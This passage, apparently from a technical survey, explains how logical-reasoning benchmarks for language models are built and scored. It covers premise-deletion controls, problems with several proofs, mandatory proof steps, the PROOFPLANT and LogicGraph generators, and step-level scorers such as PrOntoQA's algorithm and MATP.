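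Deleting a premise also shortens the problem, so a model could be responding to the length of the text. The pair therefore needs a control that deletes a sentence the proof doesn't use, such as "Bob is round". A model that answers "Unknown" whenever a sentence is missing would fail this control.

Clark and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on RuleTaker. They took the true questions from theories without negation and removed each sentence in turn, which gave 113,978 edited questions. In 20,746 of these, the removed sentence was critical, meaning that every proof of the answer used it, so the answer should have changed to "False". Their model had scored 99.4% on the original questions, but it got only 81.2% of the questions missing a critical sentence right and still answered "True" to the rest. When the removed sentence was irrelevant, the model kept the correct answer more than 99%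 of the time.

### When another proof survives

Deleting a premise from the stored proof doesn't always change the answer. The RuleTaker theory about Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave includes the fact that Dave is green. If the program deletes that fact, Dave is still green, because he is rough and rough people are green. Answering the question now takes one inference instead of a lookup. If the program had changed the stored answer to "False", it would mark a correct reply wrong, and the model would seem to be ignoring its premises.

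This would often happen with ProverQA. Juran and colleagues found that 54% of its hard problems can be solved with fewer premises than the reference chain cites, compared with 30% of medium problems and 8% of easy ones. In each of these problems, at least one cited premise can be removed without changing the answer.

Clark and colleagues avoided the problem by recording every proof and treating a sentence as critical only if it appeared in all of them. A program can also run a solver on the edited premises and store the answer.

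They left out theories with negation because, under the closed-world assumption, deleting a premise can make a statement true. In the earlier example about Erin, deleting the added fact that she is blue would restore the proof that she is big and quiet.

### ProofWriter's missing facts

ProofWriter includes a task that reverses the deletion. The model receives an open-world theory and a statement that the theory does not prove. It has to list every fact, other than the statement itself, that would make the statement provable if added to the theory on its own. If there is no such fact, the answer is "None".

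Tafjord and colleagues found the answers by exhaustive search. For each theory, their program listed every possible statement and every possible additional fact, and a theorem prover tested each combination. The set based on D3 has 34,915 questions, with an average of 1.1 missing facts and a maximum of 11.

In one example, the statement is "Dave is rough", and the theory contains the rules that young people are smart, all white people are smart, and smart people are rough. The printed answer lists two missing facts, "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart", but adding "Dave is white" would also make the statement provable. Either the example contains a misprint or the stored list is incomplete. If the list is incomplete, a model that gave all three facts would fail the strict score, which requires an exact match.

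Tafjord and colleagues' model produced the exact list for 94.5% of the D3 questions. It found 98.5% of the facts that completed a one-step proof, but only 75.8% of those that completed a four-step proof. Adding one of the listed facts to a question can also create a matched pair, since the answer changes from "Unknown" to "True" and everything else stays the same.

### Groups of three

Juran and colleagues combined two edits in groups of three questions:

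- The statement follows from the premises, so the answer is "entailment".
- The statement is the same, but a premise that every proof needs is missing, so the answer is "neutral".
- The premises are complete, but the statement is negated, so the answer is "contradiction".

A model that looked only at the statement could not get a whole group right, because the entailment and neutral versions ask about the same statement. If it answered "contradiction" to negated statements and "entailment" to all others, it would get two of the three questions right in every group, for an average accuracy of 67%.

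They tested Qwen3-0.6B on 201 groups after training it on different mixtures of problems:

| Training problems | Number | Groups with all three right |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction about individuals and their properties | 3,000 | 18% |
| The same, plus modal logic (about what is necessary or possible) and fully described miniature worlds | 3,000 | 22% |
| The same, but with some facts about the worlds hidden | 9,000 | 34% |

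Random guessing would complete about 4% of the groups. With every mixture, the model commonly failed by still answering "entailment" after the necessary premise was removed, and paraphrasing the problems did not change this. The mixture that hid some facts did best, but it also had three times as many examples, which may explain part of the gain. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to give only a label, so these percentages don't indicate how a large model that writes out its steps would do.

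Another 300 pairs differed only in the sentence stating whether the listed facts about a world are complete. The model trained with hidden facts changed its answer exactly when it should have in about four out of five pairs, while models trained on the other mixtures performed at chance. But the same model could not complete two thirds of the groups of three. Learning to respond to one kind of edit did not make it reliable on another, so an auditor needs separate pairs for each kind of dependence the test is meant to detect.

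## Problems with several proofs, and steps that no proof can skip

A problem's premises may allow a shorter proof than the stored one, or another proof of the same length that shares no step with it. Anyone comparing a model's reasoning with the stored proof therefore needs to know which of the proof's steps a correct solver could have skipped.

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, counted the proofs of questions in RuleTaker's deepest set. About 87% of the questions had only one proof, and 98% had three or fewer. The share with more than one proof was 7.2% for questions that a solver could answer by looking up a fact and 23.1% for those that took five inferences. Some ProofWriter questions have more than 3,000 proofs, because the alternatives for each step multiply. If a conclusion rests on five facts, and each fact has five derivations, the conclusion has 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125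 proofs.

The stored proof can also be roundabout. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes some of its proofs from the theorem prover Vampire, which proves statements by contradiction. In one example, the longest chain of reasoning in Vampire's proof has 12 steps, while a direct proof of the same statement has 8 steps in total.

### What all the proofs have in common

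Juran and colleagues measure what a problem requires by looking at all of its proofs. They count rule applications, each of which consists of an inference rule, the statements it starts from and the statement it yields. "Bob is rough, so he is green" and "Bob is round, so he is green" are therefore different steps, even though they have the same conclusion. These are the main measures:

- A mandatory step is a rule application that occurs in every proof of the answer.
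- The shortest proof is the one with the fewest levels, so its length is a depth.
- The smallest proof is the one with the fewest rule applications in total.
- A minimal premise set is enough to prove the answer, but would no longer be enough without any one of its members.

In the earlier example with the unlucky distractors, Bob can be proved green in two steps (he is big, so he is rough, so he is green) or in one (he is round, so he is green). The one-step proof is both the shortest and the smallest. There are two minimal premise sets, one with three premises and one with two. No step is mandatory, because the two proofs share no steps. Without the distractors, both planted steps would be mandatory.

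A program can find the mandatory steps without listing all the proofs:

1. Find any proof of the answer.
2. Forbid one of its steps, leaving all the premises in place, and derive everything that still follows.
3. If the answer no longer follows, the step is mandatory. If it does, some other proof avoids the step.
4. Repeat this for each remaining step of the proof.

Testing the steps of one proof is enough, because every proof contains all the mandatory steps. A ten-step proof takes ten tests, even if the problem has thousands of other proofs.

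Finding the smallest proof is much harder. For the logics used to write ontologies, *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) showed that deciding whether a proof of a given size exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The task is hard because a proof can reuse a fact without deriving it again, so the shortest way to reach one conclusion depends on what else the proof contains. If a proof has to derive a fact again each time it uses it, a simple greedy search finds the smallest proof. Limiting depth instead of size also makes the task easy for the simpler of these logics, according to *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023).

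Juran and colleagues therefore set a limit on how many alternatives their program tracks. When it reaches the limit, the size it reports for the smallest proof is only an upper bound. The mandatory steps and the depth of the shortest proof remain exact.

### A chain with 42 proofs

Take the premises *a*, *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, where the arrow means "if … then", and the conclusion *c*. If modus ponens is the only inference rule, there is one proof, and both of its steps are mandatory. Now allow hypothetical syllogism as well, the rule that merges "if *a* then *b*" and "if *b* then *c*" into "if *a* then *c*". This creates a second proof:

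| Proof | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the implications in turn | *a* and *a* → *b* give *b* | *b* and *b* → *c* give *c* |
| Merge the implications first | *a* → *b* and *b* → *c* give *a* → *c* | *a* and *a* → *c* give *c* |

Both proofs have two steps and use all three premises, but they share no steps, so neither contains a mandatory step. Their final steps both yield *c*, but from different statements.

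Given the fact *a* and five implications, from *a* → *b* to *e* → *f*, the conclusion *f* has 42 minimal proofs, meaning proofs with no unnecessary steps. Each step joins two neighboring pieces of the chain, so each proof corresponds to one of the 42 ways to bracket six items, the fact and the five implications. Every minimal proof takes five steps and uses all six premises, but no step occurs in all of them.

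The label "five steps" is therefore correct only for the smallest proof. A solver that merges implications in parallel needs only three levels. It first derives *b*, *b* → *d* and *d* → *f* separately, then *d*, then *f*.

A problem without mandatory steps can still be hard. If an answer has two completely separate ten-step proofs, none of the steps is mandatory, but a solver still has to find ten of them. Juran and colleagues sort problems without mandatory steps into four groups:

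- The premises already state the answer.
- One step is enough, and there is more than one such step.
- The smallest proof takes at least two steps, and a solver can combine the same premises in several ways, as in the chain. They call this re-routing.
- The smallest proof takes at least two steps, and there are several minimal premise sets. They call this over-determination. It would occur if Bob were green both because he is big (and so rough) and because he is round (and so kind).

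Re-routing depends on which inference rules a solver may use. If merging is not allowed, the number of proofs falls from 42 to one. Over-determination doesn't depend on the choice of rules, as long as they can prove everything that follows from the premises.

### Why a step count needs a stated set of rules

The number of steps in a proof depends on how much a single step may do. Alrabbaa and colleagues leave this open, and their definition even allows a proof to go from a minimal set of premises to the conclusion in one step. They point out that such a proof is sometimes the best explanation. For example, most people would accept "Bob is big, so he's rough and therefore green" without asking for the separate steps.

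Adding inference rules to a calculus can reduce the number of mandatory steps but can't increase it. A step is mandatory if every proof contains it, and avoidable if at least one proof does without it. Existing proofs stay valid when a rule is added, so avoidable steps remain avoidable, but the new rule may allow a proof that skips a previously mandatory step.

The same argument applies to minimum depth and size, which can fall but not rise because the shortest and smallest proofs remain available after the addition.

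An audit's finding that a step is unnecessary therefore holds for any solver that has at least those rules, while a finding that a step is necessary holds only for the calculus in question. Juran and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding rules that combine two ordinary steps into one. The average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7. The ranking of problems by number of mandatory steps stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the counts before and after.

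### What existing datasets require

The audit covered both logic and planning problems. All the numbers of steps are averages.

| Problems | Stated length | Smallest proof or plan | Mandatory steps | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% have no mandatory step |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% have no mandatory step |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | none | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% have no mandatory step |
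| PlanBench, Blocksworld | none | 7.6 actions | 6.3 actions | 53% have only one shortest plan |
| ProverQA, hard | 6 to 9 | not measured | not measured | in 54%, a smaller premise set than the one cited is enough |

ProofWriter questions come close to requiring their stated depth. A few have thousands of proofs, but these are rare, and alternative proofs often overlap. Saha and colleagues found that in about 75% of RuleTaker questions with four proofs, all four shared at least one fact or rule and at least one connection.

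The result also depends on the calculus. Juran and colleagues translated ProofWriter's theories into if-then rules that a solver applies to facts. If the solver could also merge the rules with each other, many of the 4.74 steps would become avoidable, as they did in the chain. The gap between ProofWriter and FLD×2 is therefore partly due to the different steps their calculi allow.

**FLD×2**'s calculus includes merging. Its stated length also includes steps that apply a general rule to an individual, which the audit doesn't count. Without them, the average stated length of the depth-5 problems is 4.35. About half of these problems have a proof shorter than that. From depth 1 to depth 5, the average number of mandatory steps rises only from 0.84 to 2.08, while the average number of minimal proofs rises from 1.0 to 3.6. When Juran and colleagues added contraposition, which turns "if A then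 B" into "if not B then not A", the depth-5 problems averaged only 1.37 mandatory steps.

In every audited FLD×2 problem, the premises of the gold proof were the only minimal premise set. A model may combine those premises in another order, but it needs all of them.

**ZebraLogic** consists of puzzles in which a set of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. The audit examined what a solver needs to fill in one cell of the solution grid, excluding cells that require an argument by cases. Every clue is necessary for the complete grid. A single cell can usually be derived in several ways, but nearly always from the same clues, since only 6% of the cells had a second minimal set of clues. A correct answer about one cell is therefore weak evidence that a model used the interactions between clues that make the puzzle difficult.

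In Blocksworld, the steps are actions. "Action landmark" is the planning term for an action that every valid plan has to contain, and *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines it formally. All six actions in the earlier three-block plan are landmarks. Block C starts on A, so the arm has to unstack it, and C has to end up on the table as the base of the tower. A and B both start on the table and have to leave it. The two stacking actions produce the two goal facts.

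An action can be necessary within one plan without being a landmark, which is an action or fact that every plan must include. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is only that A is clear and the arm is empty. After unstacking C, the arm can put it on the table or on B. Each of these two-action plans needs its second action, but only the unstacking occurs in both. *ACPBench* (2024), a test of reasoning about plans, has a separate task for each kind of necessity. In one, the model must decide whether an action can be removed from a given plan, which a program can check quickly. In the other, it must decide whether a fact has to become true in every plan, which is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in general.

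*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) avoids this difficulty with a simplified removal test. The test removes every action that would make a fact true, then checks whether the goal is still reachable if actions never delete facts. If the goal is unreachable even in this easier version, the fact is a landmark. The test can miss landmarks, because a plan that works without deletions may fail with them. PlanBench's problems are small enough that Juran and colleagues could search them exactly.

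For ProverQA, the audit covered only the premises. The reference chains cite unnecessary premises most often in the hard problems, which have the longest proofs, so they are least reliable there as a guide to which premises a model must use.

### Building problems in which every step is necessary

A generator could sample proofs in the usual way and keep only the problems whose planned steps are all mandatory. This works for short proofs. In propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", 52% of problems with eight rule applications passed, but only 5% of those with 30 did. Longer proofs have more places for shortcuts, and many of the shortcuts lie inside the planned proof, so removing distractors does not help.

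Juran and colleagues built a generator called PROOFPLANT that avoids most shortcuts while it constructs the proof:

1. The user specifies a target, such as the rules that the proof should use or the shape it should have.
2. The program starts from the conclusion and works backwards, adding one rule application at a time. It keeps a catalog of proof fragments that have known shortcuts, and rejects any addition that would complete one of them.
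3. It fills the finished structure with new names and adds distractors.
4. A solver determines the answer, and the program runs the removal test on the complete problem, including the distractors.
5. If every planned step is mandatory, the program outputs the problem with a certificate. Otherwise, it identifies the fragment that the shortcut bypassed, adds a general version of that fragment to the catalog, and tries again.

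The simplest catalog entry comes from the chain. When one use of modus ponens supplies the fact for another, a solver can merge the two implications instead. This is true for any statements, so the program has to establish it only once for each calculus. The catalog for propositional logic starts with six such entries, and building it takes about a second.

One of PROOFPLANT's problems has these premises (with the wording slightly simplified):

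- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

The question is whether Kenji is calm. The planned proof has five steps:

| Step | Conclusion | What it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tara does not drink tea. | Tea would make Grace busy, and she is not busy. |
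| 2 | If Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. | Jonas studies law. |
| 3 | Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Nora is not happy. | step 3 |
| 5 | Kenji is calm. | Nora or Kenji, and step 4 |

Under the problem's inference rules, there is exactly one minimal proof, and all five of its steps are required. Step 3 uses an implication derived in step 2 and a fact from step 1. The merging shortcut doesn't apply because step 1 doesn't use modus ponens.

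PROOFPLANT produced a valid problem for nearly every request, including requests for 60-step proofs, in well under a second each. The catalog is useful mainly for speed. Without it, building backwards and discarding failures succeeded for 56% of 30-step propositional requests when the program was allowed eight tries, and for 98% when it was allowed 64. The catalog raised the rate to 100% and made each successful problem about three and a half times faster to produce than with the 64-try method.

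The method also limits which problems it can produce. If the calculus allows a solver to merge implications, PROOFPLANT can never plan a simple chain of modus ponens, because no such chain is mandatory. This excludes problems like the one about Fae the cat. A designer who wants them has to leave merging out of the calculus, and the claim that every step is necessary then holds only for solvers that don't merge.

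The certificate lets someone else confirm the result without trusting the generator. It contains the proof, the steps and premises claimed to be mandatory, and a formal statement of the question for a solver. A separate checker, which shares no code with the generator, verifies each step and repeats the removal tests. If the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement, the certificate instead describes small example worlds in which all the premises are true, with the statement true in one and false in another. Juran and colleagues ran the checker on 540 certificates, and it accepted them all. They then damaged the certificates, such as by altering a step or deleting a mandatory premise, and the checker caught every change that made a certificate invalid. The certificate covers only the formulas, so the checker would miss a mistake in the English.

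### Temporary assumptions

Neither the audit nor PROOFPLANT can handle proofs that make a temporary assumption, such as proofs by cases. This limitation and existential statements ("something is …") together excluded 16% of the FLD×2 problems, and 35% of those at depth 5. The limitation would also exclude the proofs by cases and by contradiction in PrOntoQA-OOD.

The restriction also limits what "mandatory" means for the remaining problems. A solver can prove by contradiction that Kenji is calm. If he weren't, Nora would be happy. Since Jonas studies law, Nora would be unhappy if Tara didn't drink tea, so Tara would have to drink tea. That would make Grace busy, but she isn't, so Kenji is calm.

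This argument is valid even though it never establishes that Tara does not drink tea or that Nora is not happy. The certificate correctly lists these steps as mandatory, but only because its calculus has no rule for contradiction. A language model can reason by contradiction unless the prompt specifies which rules to use.

Extending the method to such arguments would take a removal test that also tracks which assumptions each step depends on.

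### Listing every minimal proof

Another approach is to store all of a problem's proofs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, generated 900 problems, each with 2 to 19 solutions. Their program builds a proof backwards from the conclusion, using seven common forms of argument. It then returns to an intermediate conclusion and derives it again from different premises. Repeating this gives a network of overlapping proofs. To prevent unplanned solutions, each new premise uses new symbols unless the program deliberately shares it between proofs. Prover9 checks every step and confirms that the premises don't contradict each other.

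In one problem, the task is to prove that a research team completes a study of drought-resistant wheat. There are 20 premises and four solutions. One solution uses the fieldwork, which takes place in spring or summer. The team has advanced sensors, so spring fieldwork would be enough to complete the study, and by another rule summer fieldwork would be enough too. Another solution uses the team's ethical guidelines. The team doesn't violate them, so it follows them, and therefore it doesn't publish preliminary findings. But it would publish them if it failed to complete the study, so it completes the study. These two solutions share no premises. If a test stored only the fieldwork proof and compared answers with it, the ethics proof would get no credit.

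In LogicGraph, Wu and colleagues count a solution as new only when it has a new minimal premise set, so the chain with 42 proofs would have one solution. Their list of solutions therefore covers over-determination but not re-routing. If a model uses the listed premises in an unexpected order, a person or a prover still has to check its steps.

A complete list of solutions is hard to verify for large problems because the alternatives multiply. A proof with ten stages and two possible supporting premises at each stage has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 minimal premise sets. Juran and colleagues searched for missing solutions in LogicGraph and found none in the problems with up to seven solutions. For problems with eight or more, the search finished within its two-minute limit in only 24% of cases, again without finding an omission. None of these larger problems contained a premise that every solution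 used, so checking for any single premise could not establish whether a model had reasoned correctly.

LogicGraph also measures how many of a problem's solutions a model finds when asked for as many as possible, which can't be measured with a single stored proof. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, gave at least one valid proof for 96% of the problems but found only 60% of the listed solutions. On a problem with four solutions, OpenAI's o3 offered several proofs that all rested on the same premises. Finding few of the solutions shows that a model explores few alternatives, but it isn't a reasoning error, because one valid proof is enough to answer the question.

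### When a departure from the gold proof counts against a model

If the generator has stored one proof and established nothing about any others, a step of that proof missing from the model's chain is not evidence of a mistake. In a typical depth-5 problem in FLD×2, only about two specific steps must appear in every correct chain. The auditor should check whether the model's steps are valid before comparing them with the stored proof.

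A chain that omits a mandatory step is not a complete proof in the stated calculus. The model may have guessed, but it may also have argued by contradiction or combined two steps in one sentence. Deducting points is fair if the prompt listed the permitted rules and asked for every step. Without such instructions, the missing step is only a reason for the auditor to look more closely at that part of the chain.

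If the premises a model cites don't include a complete minimal set that proves the conclusion, no valid reasoning can reach the conclusion from them. A solver can check this by testing the cited premises directly, without a list of all the minimal sets. A failed check shows a gap in the written chain, though the model may have used a premise without citing it.

If a test stores several proofs of a problem, the scorer can compare the model's chain of reasoning with the closest one. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of more expressive logic, compares the chain with up to three similar stored derivations and keeps the best score. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does something similar for science problems with images, after finding that a sound solution could score poorly against a single reference. If the stored list may be incomplete, a low score could still mean that the model found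 a valid proof missing from the list.

Exact comparison is justified for ProofWriter because its theories are small enough for a program to list every proof under its simple rules. Tafjord and colleagues gave credit to a proof only if it exactly matched one of the stored proofs. The same criterion would reject 41 of the 42 correct proofs of the five-implication chain if the problem used a richer calculus and had only one stored proof.

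## Scoring a written chain of thought step by step

A program that scores a written chain has to convert the model's sentences into formal steps, test each step, and decide whether the steps form a proof. A plan validator does this for lists of actions. For deductions, Saparov and He published PrOntoQA's scoring procedure in enough detail for a reader to apply it by hand.

### PrOntoQA's algorithm

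The program receives the context, the gold chain and the model's chain.

1. It parses every sentence into a formula with the generator's grammar.
2. It goes through the model's chain in order and tests whether each formula follows from the context and the sentences accepted so far. For a statement about an individual, such as "Fae is a carnivore", it looks for a rule that would yield the statement, then tries to establish the rule's condition in the same way. For a general statement, such as "Cats are mammals", it looks for a path of rules from "cat" to "mammal".
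3. It counts the rule applications that the sentence required. Copying a premise from the context counts as one, and so does each use of modus ponens.
4. It compares the sentence with the gold proof.
5. If the sentence follows, the program adds it to the accepted ones. At the end, the proof counts as correct if the accepted sentences include the gold conclusion.

Each sentence gets a rating on three dimensions:

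- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by the inference rules that the gold proofs use, which are copying a premise and modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger calculus, and invalid if it doesn't follow at all. The only extra rule the program checks is the one that merges "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals", because Saparov and He found no others in the models' chains.
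- **Atomicity.** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one rule application.
- **Utility.** A step is misleading if it starts from the gold proof but its conclusion is not part of that proof. Every other valid step counts as "correct", even if it contributes nothing.

Here is how the ratings apply to variants of the chain about Fae:

| What the model writes | Rating |
|---|---|
| "Fae is a carnivore", after stating that Fae is a cat and that cats are carnivores | strictly valid, atomic, correct |
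| "Fae is a carnivore", straight after "Fae is a cat" | strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| "Fae is a mammal", after stating that Fae is a carnivore and that carnivores are mammals | strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| "Fae is a mammal", straight after "Fae is a carnivore" | strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous" | broadly valid, correct |
| "Every cat is a mammal" | broadly valid, misleading |
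| "Every carnivore is a cat" | invalid |

Saparov and He call a step canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct.

The utility rating is hard to apply exactly. "Every cat is not herbivorous" combines two rules from the gold proof into a statement that the proof doesn't contain, so by the definition it should be misleading, but Saparov and He list it as correct. Conversely, a program written from their printed pseudocode would not mark "Fae is a mammal" as misleading, because the pseudocode counts the rule "carnivores are mammals" as one of the step's premises, and that rule isn't in the gold proof. Any reported rate of misleading steps should therefore include an explanation of how they were counted.

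### Four criteria for a correct proof

Proof accuracy depends on which steps may appear on the path from the premises to the conclusion.

| Criterion | Steps allowed on the path |
|---|---|
| Strict | canonical steps only |
| "Skip" | canonical steps and strictly valid steps that leave something out |
| Broad | canonical steps and broadly valid steps |
| Valid | any strictly or broadly valid step |

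All four criteria apply only to the path. A chain can contain invalid sentences elsewhere and still count as a correct proof, so "proof accuracy" doesn't mean the share of chains without mistakes.

The "skip" and valid criteria also set no limit on how much a step may leave out. If a model wrote only "Fae is not herbivorous", the program would derive that sentence from the context, accept it, and match it to the gold conclusion. A model that wrote only a random guess between each question's two possible conclusions would therefore have a proof accuracy of about 50%.

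Saparov and He nevertheless recommend the valid criterion, the most permissive of the four, because it agreed best with answer accuracy across their 48 experiments. This is weak support, because a model that states the right conclusion usually gives the right label too, so the two scores would agree even if the steps in between were missing. The strict criterion avoids this problem but rejects proofs in which a person or model leaves out obvious steps. A designer could use the count from stage 3 to set a standard between the two, such as at most three rule applications per sentence.

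### Scoring the chain about Alex

Saparov and He show InstructGPT's wrong answer to the question of whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The correct answer is "False", because Alex is also a dumpus and dumpuses are not hot. InstructGPT wrote 21 sentences and then answered "True". After the first sentence, the other 20 come in pairs of a rule and a conclusion.

| Rule | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
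| (none) | Alex is a zumpus. | canonical |
| Zumpuses are tumpuses. | Alex is a tumpus. | both canonical |
| Tumpuses are wumpuses. | Alex is a wumpus. | both canonical |
| Wumpuses are impuses. | Alex is an impus. | both canonical |
| Every impus is a dumpus. | Alex is a dumpus. | both canonical |
| Dumpuses are vumpuses. | Alex is a vumpus. | both valid, conclusion misleading |
| Every vumpus is a numpus. | Alex is a numpus. | both valid |
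| Numpuses are jompuses. | Alex is a jompus. | both invalid |
| Jompuses are rompuses. | Alex is a rompus. | rule valid, conclusion invalid |
| Rompuses are zumpuses. | Alex is a zumpus. | both valid |
| Zumpuses are feisty. | Alex is feisty. | both valid |

The first nine sentences match the gold proof. At "dumpus", two rules in the context apply. The rule that dumpuses are not hot would finish the proof, but InstructGPT used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. The resulting sentence, "Alex is a vumpus", is true but leads away from the answer.

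"Alex is a numpus" is equally useless but doesn't count as misleading, because it starts from "Alex is a vumpus", which is already outside the gold proof. The label applies only to steps that leave the gold proof. By that definition, "Alex is feisty" should also be misleading, since it starts from "Alex is a zumpus", the first sentence of the gold proof, but Saparov and He count only one misleading step in this chain.

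The context has no rules about what numpuses are, so the chain had reached a dead end. InstructGPT continued with "Numpuses are jompuses", but the rules imply only the converse, that every jompus is a numpus. The next two conclusions, that Alex is a jompus and a rompus, depend on this false rule. The algorithm rejects them too, because a later step can use only the context and sentences already accepted.

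The chain fails all four criteria because "Alex is not hot" never appears. But 18 of its 21 sentences are valid, so averaging over sentences would give it a score of 86%. If InstructGPT had gone on to write "Every dumpus is not hot" and "Alex is not hot", the chain would have passed even the strict criterion, despite its three invalid sentences.

### Matching a stored proof

PrOntoQA's scorer accepts any valid route to the conclusion, while the exact matching used for ProofWriter accepts only the proofs stored in the dataset. Saha and colleagues also used exact matching for PRover, a 2020 model that predicts which facts and rules belong to a proof and how they connect.

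This method rejects correct proofs that are missing from the stored list. It also rejects correct proofs with a harmless extra step, such as deriving that Bob is kind when the goal is to prove that he is green. It gives no partial credit, so a five-step proof with one wrong citation scores the same as a proof with random citations.

If the stored proofs are correct, exact matching accepts few faulty proofs, except those that cite the right sentence for the wrong reason. To use it on an ordinary chain of thought, someone must first identify the premises each sentence depends on, and any mistakes in identifying them carry over into the score.

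### Translating the chain and running a theorem prover

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, which scores chains written in the model's own words. GPT-4o translates the premises, the chain and the statement in question into first-order logic in one pass, so that it uses the same names throughout. A theorem prover, Vampire, then labels each sentence of the chain "true" if the premises prove it, "false" if they refute it, and "unknown" otherwise. If Vampire can't parse the formulas, or its result for the statement in question disagrees with the known answer, GPT-4o translates everything again, up to three attempts.

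MATP then looks for a proof within the chain. It collects the true sentences, leaving out any that follow from those already collected, and uses the prover to check whether the collected sentences determine the answer without the premises.

Zheng and colleagues ran MATP on 10,830 chains of thought written by ten models. They also labeled the steps in 600 chains by hand and compared MATP's labels with those of two language models acting as judges.

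| | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises translated into an equivalent formula | 100% | 99.97% | 88.3% |
| Chains that MATP could not analyze | 1.0% | 1.2% | 31.9% |
| Agreement with human step labels: MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| Agreement: GPT-4o as judge | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| Agreement: DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

Agreement here is the macro F1 score, which gives the labels "true", "false" and "unknown" equal weight however rare they are, so a few mistakes on a rare label can change the score a lot. On ProofWriter, MATP's scores for the ten models ranged from 52 to 100, each based on only 20 chains. MATP did much better than the judges on all three datasets, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

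MATP rejects correct steps when the translation is wrong. In one chain, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o dropped the first "pet" and produced a formula meaning that every dog is a pet, which the premises don't support, so MATP recorded an error in a correct chain. Other mistranslations treated "either … or" as allowing both options, or used different names for the same idea in different sentences.

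The procedure accepts some faulty chains because it tests each sentence against the problem's premises instead of the model's earlier sentences. Any true consequence of the premises passes, even if nothing the model wrote supports it. The search for a proof has a similar gap. If the model states the right conclusion, that sentence is true, so it is added to the collection and is enough to prove the answer by itself. As printed, the procedure would accept a correct guess with no reasoning, as PrOntoQA's permissive criteria would.

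### Requiring a formal summary

Chen and colleagues had their model reason freely first and then summarize its reasoning in formal steps, which need no translation. The summary is a list in JSON, a common format for structured data, with one step per entry. Each step must name its inference rule and can cite at most four premises and earlier steps, and the last step must match one of the answer options. The prover tests each conclusion against the support it cites, so a true conclusion with the wrong support fails, unlike in MATP.

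The format rejects sound reasoning if the model makes a formatting mistake, omits a premise, or lists five premises. It also has no place for temporary assumptions, so to argue by contradiction, the model has to rewrite each assumption as the "if" part of a conditional statement.

The prover can still accept steps that are too large. In Fae's problem, one entry could cite the proof's three premises and conclude that she is not herbivorous. The prover would confirm it, although the entry shows none of the intermediate reasoning. The prover would also accept an entry that cites an unnecessary premise, since extra premises never invalidate this kind of inference.

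The most important gap is that the prover checks only the summary. The free reasoning before it may contain errors that don't appear in the summary, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fully verified summary doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. They had to use another language model to judge the free reasoning.

They also tried a stricter format, having the model write complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every detail. Even with training, only 14% of its answers to ProverQA's hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs that passed usually consisted of one command that makes Lean find the proof automatically, so they showed little about how the model had reasoned.

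### What breaks with long, free-form reasoning

Each of these scorers treats a sentence as a final claim. Models trained to reason at length also write plans, questions, guesses and corrections, sometimes even when a test asks for a finished answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete proofs in a small formal language explained in the prompt. Mistral's Magistral model used the comments in its proofs to try out ideas, including inferences it then called wrong. More than 10% of Claude Opus 4's proofs had comments such as "Wait" or "Hmm". When the task was to describe an error in a proof it had been given, Grok-4 once wrote a page containing "wait" ten times and concluded that the proof was probably correct.

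Some sentences, such as "Let's see where the rule about carnivores leads", can't be parsed as logical statements because they make no claim. PrOntoQA's scorer would mark this one as incorrect. Zheng and colleagues remove sentences that contain words such as "possible", "contradict" or "not necessarily" before translating the rest. This removes speculation, but it would also delete "That would contradict the fact that Grace is not busy", which could be the central step in a proof by contradiction.

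A model may abandon a line of reasoning even though each step is valid. For example, it might infer that Fae, a carnivore, is a mammal and therefore a vertebrate, then notice that this doesn't help and go back. A scorer that looks for a path to the conclusion can ignore the detour, but a comparison with the gold chain would penalize it. If the detour begins with an assumption, such as "Suppose Kenji is not calm", MATP would label that sentence false because the premises refute it. It would do the same to an assumption in a legitimate proof by contradiction. Ordinary prose doesn't always make clear where such an assumption stops applying.

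A model may correct itself partway through a chain of thought, as in "Fae is herbivorous. No, carnivores aren't, so she is not herbivorous." The first sentence is false, and the second correctly repairs it. This chain fails if every sentence must pass, but it passes under PrOntoQA's criteria, which don't record the correction. A more informative scorer would count withdrawn errors separately from uncorrected ones and check that no later step relies on the withdrawn claim.

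People normally skip a few steps when they write out their reasoning, but a long gap between steps may mean that the model guessed. PrOntoQA's scorer can measure a gap by the number of rule applications it skips, while an automated prover with no limit will fill a gap of any length.

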